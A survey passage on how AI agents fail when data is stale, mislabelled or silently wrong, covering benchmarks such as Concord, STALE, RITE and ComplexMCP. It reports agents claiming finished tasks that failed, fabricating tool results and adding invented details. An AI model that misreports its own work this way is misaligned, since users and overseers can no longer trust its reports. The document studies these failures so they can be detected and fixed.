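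Their system, TK-Boost, learns such rules from an agent's mistakes. It gives the agent practice questions for which people have written correct queries. When the agent gets one wrong, TK-Boost changes the agent's query one part at a time until the result is right, then writes a general rule, such as using "name" instead of "brand" to identify brands. It also records which columns and operations the rule applies to. When the agent later drafts a query that uses those columns, TK-Boost finds the rule and prompts the agent to revise the draft.

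In a test with GPT-4.1, an older model, TK-Boost reduced data-selection errors from 38.0% to 27.6%. The researchers counted a data-selection error whenever a wrong query used different tables or columns from the reference query, even if it had other mistakes. Accuracy was 44.6% when TK-Boost selected a few relevant rules for each part of the query, compared with 35.6% when the agent received all the rules and 27.7% when it received none.

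Agarwal and colleagues show that an agent can reuse knowledge of how to query a database, but TK-Boost depends on people who already have that knowledge to provide it. In this test, it learned from a quarter of the benchmark's questions, each with a correct query. After learning the rules, the agent still chose the wrong data in more than a quarter of queries.

Copies of tables cause a related problem. Firms often keep a production table for real work and copies of it for testing or preparing data. These copies can have the same columns and nearly the same contents. If a copy of the refund table repeated a tenth of the original rows, a true total of 41,200 would become about 45,300, which would still look plausible.

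In *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning*, Zhang, Arık and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on such copies. They added partial tables, duplicates and copies with missing values or broken links to five databases, so that each collection had between 108 and 208 tables. The agent, Metadata Reasoner, could read table descriptions, check the tables' contents and test whether two tables could be joined. It never selected a damaged or incomplete copy in 758 questions.

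However, the descriptions identified the bad copies. Some included the phrase "Dirty STG version" (STG is staging, where firms prepare data before use), and the table names had endings such as "_test" or "_nulls". The result shows that an agent can use good labels to avoid bad tables, but not how often it would recognize an unlabelled copy.

The comparison with ordinary search also needs care. Zhang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected tables that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tables that the agent selects):

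$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Metadata Reasoner scored 93.5%, compared with 30.0% for a search that matched tables to the question by similarity of meaning. But the search always returned ten tables, so if a question had three correct tables and the search found them all, its precision would still be 30% and its F1 score only 46%. On a separate benchmark of real datasets, Metadata Reasoner scored 88.6%, and an agent that explored the tables using SQL scored 77.9%.

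In one run on those real datasets, Metadata Reasoner chose tables that differed from the reference set in 25 of 104 tasks. In six of these, its tables were still sufficient to answer the question, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the source is wrong.

In five others, the agent couldn't have known the right table in advance. One task asked about water quality at a beach during the wettest summer on record. Each year had its own water-quality table, so the agent first had to query the rainfall data to find the year. Metadata Reasoner normally chooses all its tables before any query runs. On ten tasks of this kind, letting it request intermediate results raised the share of correct final answers from 79.0% to 84.3%.

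## What happens when an agent's information is out of date?

An agent can choose the right table, read it correctly and still give a wrong answer because the data has changed. In the refund example, the figure of 40,100 was correct until somebody in accounts posted a late correction.

An agent can end up using outdated information in three ways. The source may change after the agent reads it, leaving only the old value in the context. Something the agent saved in an earlier session may no longer be true because of later events. Or the context may contain both the old value and the new one, and the model uses the old one.

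A model can't take account of a correction that never reached its context, so either the harness has to report the change or the agent has to read the source again. Rereading may not help if the new value is already in the context and the model still uses the old one.

### When the source changes after the agent reads it

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition of a stale observation. Suppose an agent reads a source, $R$, at step $i$ and records the result as $o_i$. At a later step, $j$, the observation is stale if it is still in the context, $C^j$, but a fresh read would return something else:

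$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

In one example, a coding agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent wrongly answers no.

A stale observation doesn't always cause a wrong answer. If the new threshold were 80, an order of 60 still wouldn't qualify. An observation's age doesn't show whether it is stale, because a figure can go out of date within a second or still match its source a week later. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) instead calls any observation stale once it is older than a set number of turns, and replaces its content with a placeholder. That would hide many figures that are still correct and keep a recent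 one that is already wrong.

Actions can go stale too. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which is about agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a stale action as one that was valid when the model chose it but is no longer valid because the screen has changed. For example, an agent might click where a button was just before it moved.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of stale observations on 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered a fact in each task, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent read the altered sentence, a program restored the original. The file then supported the correct answer, but the agent's context still held the altered version. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

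| Safeguard | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert naming the modified file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repairs the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No alteration, for comparison | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question when the files were unaltered, so the questions weren't too hard. The scores without a safeguard may overstate the models' performance, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and a model could have known some of the answers from training.

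The alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22, the alert arrived only when the agent was already trying to answer.

Concord, the program Liu and colleagues built, avoids relying on the model's reaction. It works in three steps:

1. Registration: when a tool result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, which version, and which part of it the agent read.
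2. Invalidation: when the source changes, Concord looks up every observation that depends on it and checks whether the edit overlaps with the part the agent read.
3. Repair: if the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. If it is large, Concord removes the observation and makes the agent read the source again.

Across the three models, repair with Concord also used 46.4% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than making the agent view each change.

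The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues constructed every race between reading and editing, so the test can't show how often sources change during real runs. They tested only local files, and their prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. To catch the late correction in the refund example, Concord would need a connection to the accounts database, which its design allows for but the test didn't include. Concord also doesn't correct the agent's own conclusions. If the agent had already copied 40,100 into a summary, Concord would correct the query result, but the summary would still be wrong.

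### When later events overtake a memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, for example about a user's job, address or habits. The program that manages these notes is usually called the agent's memory. A note can become wrong when the user's life changes, even if nobody edits the note's source.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented scenarios. Each one contains two relevant conversations, placed among many unrelated ones. In the earlier conversation, the user reveals a fact. In the later one, the user mentions something that makes the fact untrue but never says so. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and distinguish two types:

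- In a Type I conflict, both conversations concern the same fact. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In a Type II conflict, the new information changes something that the old fact depends on. A user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg.

The benchmark then asks three kinds of question about each scenario. A state resolution question is direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. A premise resistance question assumes the old fact is still true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. An implicit policy adaptation question mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. To answer that well, the model has to account for the broken leg without being reminded of it.

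The best model in the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. The benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem* (icedreamc), later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 28.3%. The most recent model with a published score appears to be Claude Sonnet 5; *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) built a memory system on it.

| Question | Conflict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 with search |
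|---|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Type I | 92.0% | 50.5% | 61.5% |
| State resolution | Type II | 69.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| Premise resistance | Type I | 30.0% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Premise resistance | Type II | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Type I | 71.0% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Type II | 55.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Overall | Both | 55.2% | 28.3% | 39.5% |

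The last column doesn't compare the models fairly because Claude Sonnet 5 received only excerpts that a search program had picked from the history, while the other two received the whole history. A different judge also graded its answers. With the benchmark's own judge, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 37.5%.

All three models did worst when the question assumed the old fact. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always identify a Type I fact as out of date, but when a question assumed the fact was still true, it accepted the false premise in most cases. Users will often phrase requests this way, because people don't usually check their assumptions before asking for help.

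Type II conflicts were harder throughout, and other research supports this. *MEME*, another memory benchmark, includes tasks where changing one fact alters others that depend on it. Six memory systems in their default configuration averaged 2.9% on these tasks.

Some of STALE's Type II inferences are debatable, though. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user might be travelling, so it would be sensible for an assistant to ask.

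An agent's memory of how to use a tool can also go out of date when the tool changes. In different interfaces to Todoist, a task-list service, priority 1 can mean the highest priority or the lowest. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task, silently changed the tool, and then gave the models a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name used it again, and the service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants.

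Agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. When a number such as a priority changed its meaning and the documentation didn't explain it, new agents succeeded in 63% of runs by following their default assumption, compared with 100% for agents with valid experience and 23% for those with outdated experience. Even when the tool's definition listed the new fields or values, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% of runs. In 347 of the 348 runs that failed despite complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done.

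Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%, but took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for an agent whose experience was still valid. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back its work without being told to and nearly always recovered. The services were synthetic and accepted every outdated request, whereas a real service that rejects unknown fields would turn many of these failures into visible errors.

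### When the new value is in the context but the model uses the old one

The agent that wrote "attendees" had the correct field name in its context, so its error differs from one caused by a missing update or by a rule lost when the harness shortens a long context.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested how agents handle outdated information in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the relevant tasks, a user set a value, such as an agreed refund, in one session and changed it in a later one, and the agent then had to act on the latest value. One version of the memory stored every past statement and retrieved those closest in meaning to the current task. With this memory, the agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, acted on the correct value in 30 of the 55 episodes where the retrieved text included it.

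In the other 25 cases, the agent didn't always use the old value. Mishra and Mishra report that agents that saw both values sometimes asked the user or averaged them. The count of 30 may be slightly low, because the program that checked whether the agent had used the value sometimes missed a use. A person reviewed 100 of the program's decisions and disagreed with seven, all of which were missed uses.

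Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. For open requests like the commuting plan, it retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were wrong. When new information contradicted an old note, LightMem often found the note, but it classified only 3.3% of the notes it found this way as needing an update.

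In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested an agent that had to cross a grid of ice and holes. The agent could see the whole current grid, but in some runs it also had a saved map on which about 14% of the squares were out of date. With GPT-4o, an older model, the agent fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the map and 28.0% of runs without it. Removing the map entries that GPT-4o judged outdated cut the rate to 31.6%, which was still no better than having no map.

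The most detailed study is *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, CICM, gives a model a conversation or log in which values change, keeps the whole history in the context and asks for the current value. In the simplest version, one variable is updated many times among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was nearly perfect when nothing changed, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated, even when the context length stayed the same. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable and none was invented.

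Stronger models handle this version well. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 tests, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. In another part of the benchmark, four reasoning models made purchasing and scheduling decisions after the constraints had changed, and each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

Guo and colleagues still made frontier models fail with logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots in a warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 tests. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18, and in another nine it ran out of space before finishing its answer. Both models got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the current state instead of the log.

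These failures differ from the ones with refunds and field names because the log doesn't state the current contents of each slot. The model has to work them out by following a long chain of moves, so an error could come from losing track partway through rather than from preferring an old value. Guo and colleagues' program finds the answer by replaying the log, and an agent that can run code could do the same.

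### Why old values win

A model can answer with an old value even when its internal activity still contains the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from that activity. They trained a probe to pick the current value from 21 candidates, then applied it to cases where the model had answered with an old value. On average, the probe gave the current value a probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.2–6.4% for probes trained on shuffled labels. These results alone don't show that the models were using the information.

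The explanation they propose involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the context contributes to the next word. Each position in the context gets a score, and higher scores mean more weight. In a simplified model with one current value and $k$ old ones, the probability of copying the current value is

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{e^{s_c/T} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

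Here $s_c$ is the score of the current value, $s_j$ is the score of each old value, and $T$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights. Suppose the current value gets three times as much weight as each old value. With one old value, the model copies the current one with probability 3/4. With six, the probability falls to 1/3, even though the current value still has the highest score.

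Measurements in real models fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values received a share of attention that was 19.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones, after adjusting for length. Guo and colleagues switched off the attention components that most favoured old values in Pythia-160M, a very small model. This corrected 38.4% of the answers that had given an old value, compared with 8.7% when they switched off random components in the same layers.

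The researchers also shifted attention directly from old values to the current one. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and every answer that had been right stayed right. A cruder version of the method did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-14B, raising accuracy from 40.5% to 41.7%, but adding a reminder of the current value to the prompt raised it to 98.5%. Both methods require a program that can already identify the current value, so they are more useful for testing the explanation than for fixing the problem. The evidence from inside the models comes only from open models, most of them small, and may not explain the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8.

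Dates can also mislead a model. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside a current entry from an authoritative tool. The largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note but always followed one that looked newer and more plausible. The note's date needed to be only one day later than the current entry's.

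Preferring the later date is usually reasonable, but here the date was false. The same problem can occur by accident in real systems. If an agent copies the old refund figure of 40,100 into a new note the day after the correction, the old figure will have a later date than the correct one.

### Keeping old values out of the answer

Sorting search results by date can put the current version of a fact first, but it leaves the old version in the context. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory search on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Searching by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, because both versions match the question about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5%.

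Results ranked below first place also affected the final answers. Murshed compared two methods that returned the same top result for every question, but one also returned more outdated versions. When the results showed no dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed between the two methods by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another.

Overwriting the old value when a new one arrives removes the conflict. In Mishra and Mishra's tests with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent took the right action in 75–100% of tasks with a changed value, depending on the area, when its memory overwrote old facts, compared with 35–70% when it used memory search. Rewriting a summary after each session worked about as well as overwriting. Combining overwriting with search was worse than overwriting alone, because the search brought the old values back. In customer support, Claude Sonnet 5 also did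 better with overwriting (100%) than with search (75%).

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer support tasks, even with complete transcripts of the earlier sessions. It often quoted the right refund but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's own statements. The benchmark counts this as failure, but a firm worried about fraud might prefer it.

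Overwriting also depends on recognizing that two statements concern the same fact. One of Murshed's methods did this by looking for the person's full name, and it returned the current value first for 97.2% of questions. That share fell to 16.9% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

Implicit conflicts are harder still, because the conflicting memories, such as a broken leg and a cycling habit, may have no words in common. CUPMem, a system by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to decide which older memories each new piece of information affects, and marks those memories as outdated before anyone asks a question. This raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On open requests, CUPMem scored only 32% for Type I conflicts and 43% for Type II.

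Sun and He point out that answers to open requests are difficult to check for outdated assumptions. A common method is to compare each claim in a draft answer with the evidence. But if a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle without naming the city, so there is no false claim to find. A checker using GPT-5.5 identified the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to open requests.

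The program StateAuditor also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft is consistent with each change. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%, with six extra model calls per question. It also rewrote 80% of drafts that had no conflict, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that made only definite repairs rewrote 3% of those drafts and scored 72.3%.

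## How do tool calls go wrong without an error message?

A tool call can fail silently because the agent asked for the wrong thing or because the tool returned a wrong answer. Either way, the request is valid, the result is well formed, and the agent continues with a wrong value in its context.

Agents respond to most explicit errors but miss many wrong values. In RITE, the set of e-commerce tests by Zhang and colleagues, one plausible wrong value cut ten models' success rates to between 35% and 53% of their rates with the correct value.

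### Mistakes that pass a format check

A format check compares a tool call with a schema, which lists the tool's name, its parameters and the type of value each takes. It rejects a misspelled tool name, or text where a number is required, but it can't detect whether the call fits the user's request.

| Mistake | Example | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A user asks how hot London was last Tuesday, and the agent calls the tool for current weather | The tool exists and London is a valid city |
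| Valid but wrong argument | A user asks about Australia, and the agent sets the region to "US" | "US" is a valid region code |
| Wrong order | The agent books a room before checking whether it is free | Each call is valid on its own |
| Misread output | A search returns three of a customer's bookings, and the agent takes the date from the wrong one | The call and its result are both correct |

The Australian example comes from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper also shows an agent entering "Australia" as the region, which caused an error because the tool accepts only abbreviations. In the earlier example, the agent entered the wrong country in the accepted format, and the tool returned no error.

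Format checks catch many other mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe an earlier taxonomy, ToolScan, with seven types of tool-use error. Four are visible in the format of the call: an invented function name, a wrong argument name, a wrong argument type and invalid formatting. The other three are a wrong argument value, too few calls and needless repetition, and an agent can make any of these errors with calls that match their schemas.

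Misread output is harder to catch because the mistake happens after the tool has run. It was the most common root cause in AgentRx's failed runs. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also lists "incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs" as one of four classes of failure in customer-service agents. One of its helper programs rewrites a tool's output before the agent acts on it.

### The 2025 study of arguments

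Xiong and colleagues made the first detailed study of how agents fill in arguments. Three annotators read runs by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and sorted the mistakes into five categories:

- Missing information: the agent leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- Redundant information: it adds a restriction the user didn't ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
- Hallucinated name: it invents a parameter that the tool doesn't have.
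- Task deviation: it supplies a valid value that doesn't fit the request, such as "US" for Australia.
- Specification mismatch: it uses the wrong type, range or format.

A hallucinated name or a mismatch usually stops the call. Task deviation and redundant information usually don't, and missing information stops it only if the tool requires the parameter.

The researchers then changed the tool's documentation, the user's request or the tool's results in 15 ways and recorded how four models responded. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, task deviation appeared in 58–59% of runs when they removed a detail from the request, and in 46% when the documentation gave the wrong data type. It appeared in about 19% when they only changed the naming style of the fields in the results. They compared each altered run with an original run that counted as correct, so some of that 19% could be ordinary variation between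 runs.

These models are now old, and newer ones make far fewer malformed calls. Arguments that are valid but wrong are still the most important category in the taxonomy, because better formatting doesn't prevent them.

### Wrong order and large sets of tools

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tested 19 models on RUT-Bench, a benchmark of 1,638 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and healthcare. Some simulated users cooperated, while others left out details, changed their minds or contradicted themselves. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 37.3% of tasks overall and 44.0% of those with a cooperative user.

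A language model classified the failures of four of these models. For all four, the most common type of failure was calling tools in the wrong order. The agents often changed a record before looking up the information they needed to decide whether to change it.

To pass a RUT-Bench task, an agent must make every essential call, follow the required order and end in the right state. An agent that books a room without checking availability fails even if the room was free. This makes success rates lower than they would be if only final states were compared, but that comparison would miss the skipped check, which will eventually lead the agent to try to book a room that is taken.

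*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a much larger set of tools. Its benchmark has 47 tasks and more than 300 tools, many of which depend on one another. To send a message, for example, an agent may first have to find the recipient's ID and unblock that contact. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate among the models tested, at 55.3%, while three human volunteers using the same tools reached 93.6%.

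Hardly any of this gap came from malformed calls. Gemini 3 Flash made none. It averaged 10.2 successful calls per task, plus 0.7 that were correctly formatted but failed when the tool ran. The volunteers averaged about 0.5 failed calls per task.

The most widespread problem was that agents assumed nothing was left over from earlier sessions. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added the items the user wanted and checked out. Every call worked as intended, but the agent hadn't looked in the cart first, so it bought the banana too.

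Adding irrelevant tools made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 noticeably less successful, but had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4. Giving the agent only the tools that seem relevant shortens the prompt, which in this benchmark contained about 30,000 tokens of tool descriptions. It also made the results worse:

| Tools available to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 55.3% | 41.8% |
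| The 30 closest in meaning to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| The 60 closest in meaning to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| A search tool the agent can use as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Li and colleagues think the search misses tools needed only as intermediate steps. A request to message a colleague doesn't mention blocked contacts, so the search may not return the tool for unblocking them.

Some failures in this benchmark came with visible errors, because the researchers deliberately made some calls fail. GPT-5.1 often gave up after these errors and told the user it had. The overall success rates therefore reflect both visible and quiet failures. Stronger models have also appeared since these tests.

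### How one wrong argument spreads

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how much damage a wrong argument does by running the same model on the same task with and without one. After the model wrote its first tool call, a program replaced one argument with another valid value. A weather request for London might become one for Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call. Its original request was correct, so it could discover the change only from that result.

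Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. The tools were simulations, so a program could work out the correct values and check every answer against them. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase depends only on the pairs in which the two runs had different outcomes:

$$\text{increase} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{286 - 47}{1085} \approx 0.220$$

$b$ is the number of pairs wrong only with the altered argument, $c$ is the number wrong only without it, and $n$ is the total number of pairs. The increase is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

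This average includes many runs that the altered argument couldn't affect. In 351 pairs, the agent made no working tool call in either run. The prompt didn't give agents the names of the tools' parameters, and the harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message included a tool call. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Choosing pairs by what happened after the change could bias this comparison, but the increase is closer to what to expect from an agent that uses its tools properly.

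Agents rarely corrected the error. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 135 of those, it also reported values that the correct data didn't support, such as another city's temperature. In other pairs, the agent left out a required call (48), declined to answer (39) or fabricated a result (27).

The scoring method made a large difference. When a panel of three language models scored the same pairs, the increase in wrong answers was only 2.5 points. The panel had reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the answer. A judge can't use that reference to check whether a temperature belongs to Mumbai or another city.

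Gurram also withdrew measurements from earlier versions of the paper, including one that seemed to show how often agents rejected wrong values. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of them, but it was making almost no tool calls. An agent that ignores its tools will look robust in any test that only corrupts tool calls.

### When the tool returns a wrong value

An agent can also make a correct tool call and get a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving models a broken calculator. They argued that most methods assumed that correct inputs produce correct outputs and that errors come with a message. The models often accepted the calculator's wrong answers, though a short warning in the prompt helped them detect more of these errors.

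A tool call can fail silently even when the tool itself works. Singh and colleagues treat silent failure as a property of the whole chain: the agent, the wrapper that translates its call, the interface that receives the call, and the tool. For example, a wrapper can mislead the agent by dropping part of the tool's result. If the agent passes that result to another tool, the next result may be incomplete too.

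Sun and colleagues asked models to judge individual outputs. Kraishan tested whether agents notice a wrong value in the middle of a longer task, when nobody has asked them to judge it. Six models worked on 24 tasks involving services such as file storage, trading and travel booking, and a program introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an error message, while others changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

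Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Agents detected the three faults that produced error messages (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) at nearly identical rates, although the faults required different responses. This suggests agents reacted mainly to the error message.

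Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. After a run with a wrong value, the final state matched that of a separate fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. Kraishan points out that a wrong value can change what the agent tells the user without changing any record. For example, if a trading agent misreports a share price but places no order, the final state will show no sign of the error.

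Reasoning models, which write out a longer chain of thought before acting, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action more often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, and an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

### The same wrong value for every agent

In most such experiments, each agent reaches the fault after a different series of steps, which makes models hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues designed RITE so that every model receives the same wrong value after the same history.

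A tool can change after developers have built an agent around it. In one example, a user mostly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions fan tokens based on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The profile tool used to describe the user's interest as "local sports", but after an update it returns "blockchain". Because this is a valid label, the agent gets no warning that it is wrong.

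Each test in RITE comes from a real e-commerce workflow, such as recommending products or summarizing a live sales broadcast. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They ran the workflow on an input from a company's production logs and recorded every tool call and result.
2. They chose a value in the record that later steps depended on, and cut the record off there.
3. They made three versions of this history, with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure.
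4. They gave the history to an agent as its own past work and let it continue for up to 25 steps.

They did this for 167 decision points in nine workflows, which gave 501 tests. If an agent repeated the original tool call, it normally got the correct value, so it always had a way to recover.

With correct values, the ten models succeeded in 71.6–82.7% of tests. The table shows what happened in the other two versions.

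| Model | Noticed the silent error | Success with silent error | Success with explicit failure | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6% | 40.3% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% | 50.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.3% | 30.2% | 55.5% | 38.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 27.7% | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| Hy3 | 21.5% | 31.0% | 55.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.2% | 32.7% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
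| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 32.0% | 54.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.8% | 33.5% | 53.1% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.1% | 34.0% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 20.8% | 30.2% | 56.4% | 38.5% |

Retention is the share of a model's normal success rate that survives a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76.5% of tests with correct values and 40.3% with silent errors:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{success with silent error}}{\text{success with correct value}} = \frac{0.403}{0.765} \approx 0.527$$

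The published figure is 0.526, probably because the researchers calculated it before rounding.

A model can score well on retention partly because its success rate with correct values is low. GPT-5.5 had the lowest such rate, 71.6%. With silent errors, its success rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B, but its retention was 7.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 led on both retention and success rate with silent errors.

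Explicit failures also reduced the agent's success rate, even though it could have repeated the call. Silent errors reduced it by a further 21 percentage points on average.

The absolute success rates are probably too low because GLM-5, the language model that judged whether each answer solved the task, was stricter than human annotators. Zhang and colleagues compared its judgments with the human majority on 100 runs, and the two agreed on 76. The human majority accepted 89 answers, while GLM-5 accepted 69, often because it required more complete evidence. GLM-5 scored all three versions of each test, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than any single rate. The automatic labels for whether the agent noticed the problem matched the human majority in 87 of the 100 runs.

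All nine workflows also come from one company's platform, so the results may not apply to agents in other fields. The researchers haven't released their code.

### Other tests show better recovery

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports much better results. The study took successful runs on HotpotQA, the multi-document question set, and replaced one important tool result with a wrong one, after which the tools worked normally. It altered 3,175 runs across three models, and the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were scored. Every original run had succeeded, so this figure is roughly comparable to retention.

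The difference probably has a lot to do with the tasks. A model may already know the facts behind a HotpotQA question or find them in another document. In RITE, the wrong value might be one shopper's interests, which the model can't know in advance and might be able to get from only one tool.

In most of the recoveries on HotpotQA, the agent reached the right answer without mentioning the bad result. Some runs in RITE must also have succeeded without any sign that the agent had seen the problem, because every model succeeded with silent errors more often than it noticed them. A user who gets the right answer may not mind, but the tool is still faulty and nobody has reported it.

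### Noticing, querying again and using the correction

To fix a silent error in RITE, an agent usually had to notice it, query the tool again and then use the corrected value. Agents failed at each stage.

RITE counted an error as noticed only if the agent said something was wrong and then did something about it. This is stricter than Kraishan's measure, and RITE also chose wrong values that were plausible, which may explain why its rates of 21–34% are so much lower than Kraishan's 58.8%.

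Agents that noticed an error often didn't go back to the tool that had produced it, and some consulted a different one instead. Agents queried the original tool again in only 147 of the 1,575 runs with a silent error, about 9%. Among runs where the agent noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded when it queried the tool again and 38.7% succeeded when it didn't. The agents chose whether to query again, so the 27-point difference may partly reflect easier cases or more capable models.

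A repeat query returned the correct value in 87 of the 147 runs, nearly always on the first attempt. In the other 60, it returned something that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one, though the result was sometimes still usable.

About a third of the runs that both noticed the error and queried again still failed. Zhang and colleagues read failed runs in which the agent had obtained usable evidence, and found three ways in which it lost that evidence:

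- **Overwriting it with a guess.** The agent used the corrected value at first and later replaced it with a rule of its own.
- **Changing it during selection.** One agent was told to choose a single topic but merged two.
- **Adding unsupported claims.** Some agents used a customer's corrected interests but invented details about how long the person had watched.

In the published example of overwriting, a silent error had shifted a live broadcast's start and end times by 140 seconds. Qwen3.6-35B didn't notice, but its next call failed because the request lacked an identifier. While fixing that call, it queried the tool again and happened to get the correct times. It then found 482 comments, including the final one. Later, when another tool returned nothing, the agent decided that the opening stage of the broadcast had lasted ten minutes and chose a much earlier comment as the last.

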